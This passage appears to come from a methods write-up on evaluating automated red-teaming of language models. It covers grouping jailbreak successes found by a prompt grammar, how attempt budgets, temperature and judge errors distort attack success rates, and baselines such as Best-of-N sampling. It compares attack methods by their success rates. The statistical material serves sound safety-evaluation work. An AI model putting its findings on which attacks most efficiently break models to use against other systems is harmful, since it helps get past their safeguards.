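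A prompt grammar offers a better way to group successes. The tester can replace one choice in a derivation at a time and run each new prompt. If replacing a choice clearly lowers the success rate, the prompt needs that choice. Prompts that need the same choices and get the same kind of unsafe reply can count as one finding.

In the umbrella example, each of the four selected prompts paired either the carrying question with a list or the wet street with a poem, so there are probably two findings. Both street prompts also asked for a playful tone, so the tester would have to try a formal one to learn whether the tone matters. The packing question worked once in five tries, and the tester needs more replies before counting it as a third finding.

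This method can still count one weakness twice if two sets of choices exploit the same flaw in the model. A developer can check by fixing the flaw behind one finding and rerunning the prompts for the other, but an outside tester usually can't. The report should therefore give the grouping rule and the number of prompts along with the number of findings. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) also warns that a high success rate can hide a lack of variety among the successful attacks.

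### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which two attacks on the same model had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 replies to each request and the second from a single reply, so they don't show which attack is better.

A tester can't work out the success rate per request from the average success rate per attempt alone. A 1% success rate per attempt becomes 63% per request after 100 attempts only if every request is equally easy to break. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate per request stays at 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation between requests with a Beta distribution. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), which also has a mean of 1%, about 22% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts.

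The ranking of attacks can also change with the call budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B with five calls per request, TAP, an attack that uses a second model to refine prompts, had a higher success rate than Best-of-N (60.5% versus 43.5%). With 100 calls, Best-of-N had the higher rate (96.0% versus 91.5%). Plotting success rate against the number of attempts would show both results.

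The target model's temperature also matters. Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing it moved success rates by up to 18 percentage points, which is a large difference. They still conclude that researchers need not report temperature, because they consider that effect small enough and the ranking of attacks didn't change. Chouldechova and colleagues found that success within 49 attempts rose with temperature, even though the success rate for a single attempt mostly stayed near 20%.

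Even with identical budgets and settings, a judge can make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give unsafe replies half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it wrongly flags more safe replies from one model and misses more unsafe replies from the other, so the measured attack success rates would average 60% and 46%.

A useful report defines success and states the number of attempts, when they stop, the target's settings, and the judge's version, instructions, and error rates on each target.

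### Baselines on the same budget

The simplest baseline is to repeat the original requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this 50 times per request on Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and their judge marked at least one response as a success for 83% of requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. A search for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, while their Qwen3 judge counted 50% and an informal check by hand counted about 42%.

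A learned grammar needs two further baselines. One draws prompts from the unevolved grammar with its starting probabilities. The other runs the same search loop but selects prompts at random, which keeps the mutation and drift but removes the judge's feedback. If the learned grammar does no better than this random search, the feedback has not helped.

Both baselines should get as many replies as the entire search used. A search with 50 generations of 500 replies uses 25,000. If 2% of replies to the unevolved grammar are unsafe, that grammar would produce about 500 real successes in 25,000 replies. The tester can then compare the number of distinct findings and, separately, the success rates of new prompts from the final grammars. Each method needs several complete runs, because chance can lead a single search to an unusually good or bad grammar.

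Simple random methods can be hard to beat. In He and colleagues' tests, Best-of-N had an average success rate of 81.3% across five models with up to 100 calls per request, compared with 43.7% for GPTFuzzer. However, Llama Guard 4 was the only judge used, and Best-of-N's measured success fell more than any other attack's when *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms. People therefore need to label the baseline's successes too.

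### Warning signs during a search

The clearest sign of trouble is a rising success rate with falling precision. In the earlier example with rules A and B, precision fell from 32% to about 6% in five generations. If people had labelled 50 of the outputs the judge marked as successes at each end of the run, they would have found about 16 real ones at the start and three at the end. Labelling a small sample every few generations is enough to notice a drop this large.

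One rule may dominate the grammar because it exposes a real weakness in the model, because of random drift, or because the judge wrongly counts its results as successes. If the cause is drift, different rules should win when the tester reruns the search. A real weakness and a systematic judge error would both tend to favour the same rule each time, so people have to label the responses the judge marked as successes for that rule to tell the two apart.

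Gains that disappear under another judge are also suspicious, but the second judge may be wrong. People should label a sample of the replies on which the two disagree, along with some on which they agree, since the judges may share mistakes. If the labels show that the first judge caused the apparent gains, the tester should restart the search from the original probabilities with a better judge. Replacing the judge only for the final count is not enough, because the first judge's verdicts have already shaped the grammar.
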